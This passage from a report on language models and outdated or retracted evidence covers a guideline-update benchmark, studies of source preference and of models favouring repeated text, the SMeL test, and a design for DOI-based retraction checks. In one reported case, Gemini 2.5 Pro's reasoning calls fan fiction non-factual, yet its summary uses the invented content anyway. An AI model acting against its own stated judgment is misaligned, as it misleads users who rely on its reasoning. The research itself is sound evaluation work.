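| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol left something out of 22 percent of its answers, but only 8 percent were clinically incorrect, so at least three in five of the incomplete answers were still acceptable advice. Two surgeons marked a sample of 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, 61 of them clinically incorrect. These rates are higher, but the sample deliberately included more of certain kinds of change, such as replacements.

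Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B most closely. Given the new evidence, the model kept outdated content in only 5.9 percent of its answers, but 41.5 percent were incomplete, leaving out details of the new recommendation. The prompt may have encouraged these omissions by asking for a direct and concise answer. The model was also less likely to reproduce longer new recommendations in full, as one would expect if it was shortening them.

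Replacements were the hardest kind of change for this model. It recognised 94.5 percent of them but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent, compared with 72.0 percent of the recommendations that the new guideline removed without replacing. There were only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the overall differences between categories, including their ranking, could be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. Answers that fully incorporated the new evidence went from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, a change within the margin of error. A stronger instruction to trust the new document therefore helps mainly with outdated content, which is a smaller problem than incomplete use of the new evidence.

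GPT-5 found the changes, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect the whole benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was nearly the same, at 31.4 points instead of 32.3. But OpenAI made both judges and the three best-scoring models, so the surgeons' grades are better evidence that the gap is real.

### Choosing between sources that disagree

ChronoEvo told the model which guideline was newer. Search results often leave that unclear, and a model may then fall back on who published each document. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations that differed in one fact. They measured how far naming the sources moved the model's choice:

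source preference = P(answer A | both tables, with sources) − P(answer A | both tables, without sources)

The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutional sources above both individual ones.

Repetition overturned this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model switched to the social media version, although the second copy added no new source. When a single table listed two social media users as its sources, the models kept using the government's version, so they responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

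This matters for superseded claims because search results often contain several copies of the same old text. For example, the FDA's 2021 announcement about Trodelvy also appears almost word for word on a medical society's site. If the results from invented tables carry over to real documents, a model could favour two copies of an old announcement over one newer notice from the regulator. Removing duplicates before the model reads the search results is the obvious defence, but Schuster and colleagues warn that this is harder with real documents, which rarely match exactly.

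Telling the models to ignore repetition weakened its effect but didn't remove it, and training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave when the table was not repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by about 78 percent when government and social media sources disagreed. The tests measured only the probability of each answer letter, with no reasoning, so the results may not apply to the stronger models that now reason before answering.

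Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, did include reasoning models. The test, whose name stands for Synthetic Media Literacy, checks whether a model ignores sources it should not trust. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of an encyclopaedia, a newspaper, a web forum or fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction.

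| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when fan fiction is the only source | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose between fan fiction and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost always chose correctly when a better source contradicted a weak one, and almost always copied the weak source when it had no other. Models also used sources they had recognised as bad. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", then included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

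Something similar could happen when a search returns a retracted paper without its retraction notice, because the model then has no competing source. Old versions should be harder to reject than fan fiction, because a replaced guideline has a trustworthy web address and the right style. Ahdritz and Kleiman left outdated documents to future work and expect them to be more difficult.

### Looking up a paper's status

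For retracted papers, a system need not rely on the model's judgment or on the search engine happening to find the notice. Most papers have a permanent identifier, a DOI, and public registers list retractions by it. A status check could work as follows:

1. Read the DOI of each paper that the search returns, or match the title and year if there is none.
2. Look for a retraction of that DOI in Crossref's records, and check whether OpenAlex marks the paper as retracted.
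3. If either does, put a status label at the start of the text with the date and reason, for example "Retracted by *The Lancet* on November 19, 2026, because the authors omitted key data."
4. Run the same check on every paper that the finished answer cites.

In Crossref's example, the field that records a retraction, "update-to", is in the notice's record and points to the paper. A system that starts from the paper must therefore either search for notices that point to it or look it up in a downloaded copy of the Retraction Watch database, which also gives the reason for the retraction.

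Labelling a paper as retracted is usually better than deleting it from the results. If the system deletes it, the model relies on its stored knowledge, and the offline models in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* rarely recognised a retraction.

OpenAlex flagged nearly all of the 400 older retractions that Gracia sampled. Gracia drew the sample from the Retraction Watch database, which OpenAlex also uses, so the result shows that OpenAlex copies that list well but is little evidence about retractions missing from it. In the 2023 counts, some 7,000 retractions appeared only in publishers' own records, so a check should use those as well.

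Status data can also wrongly mark a paper as retracted. In March 2024, *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024) reported that OpenAlex had marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex has since removed those marks. Its retraction field allows only yes or no, so it cannot represent a paper like the codeine report between February and November 2026, when the journal had issued a warning but had not yet retracted it.

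According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, staff update the database every working day, but its records of corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than its records of retractions. No published study appears to have measured how long a new notice takes to reach the database or the tools that keep their own copies of it. Any such delay is probably short compared with the years journals can take to issue a notice, during which a lookup finds nothing.

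A label also covers only the paper itself. A review article that relies on a retracted trial would pass the check unless the system looked up the article's references too. That search would also flag articles that cite the trial to criticise it, so a person or a model would have to read the citing sentence.

Outside science, programs can already read EU corrigenda and the errata to Internet standards for such checks, but clinical guidelines have no comparable public register. Operators of medical retrieval systems therefore have to record when each recommendation stopped applying and what replaced it, including the conditions that models tend to leave out.
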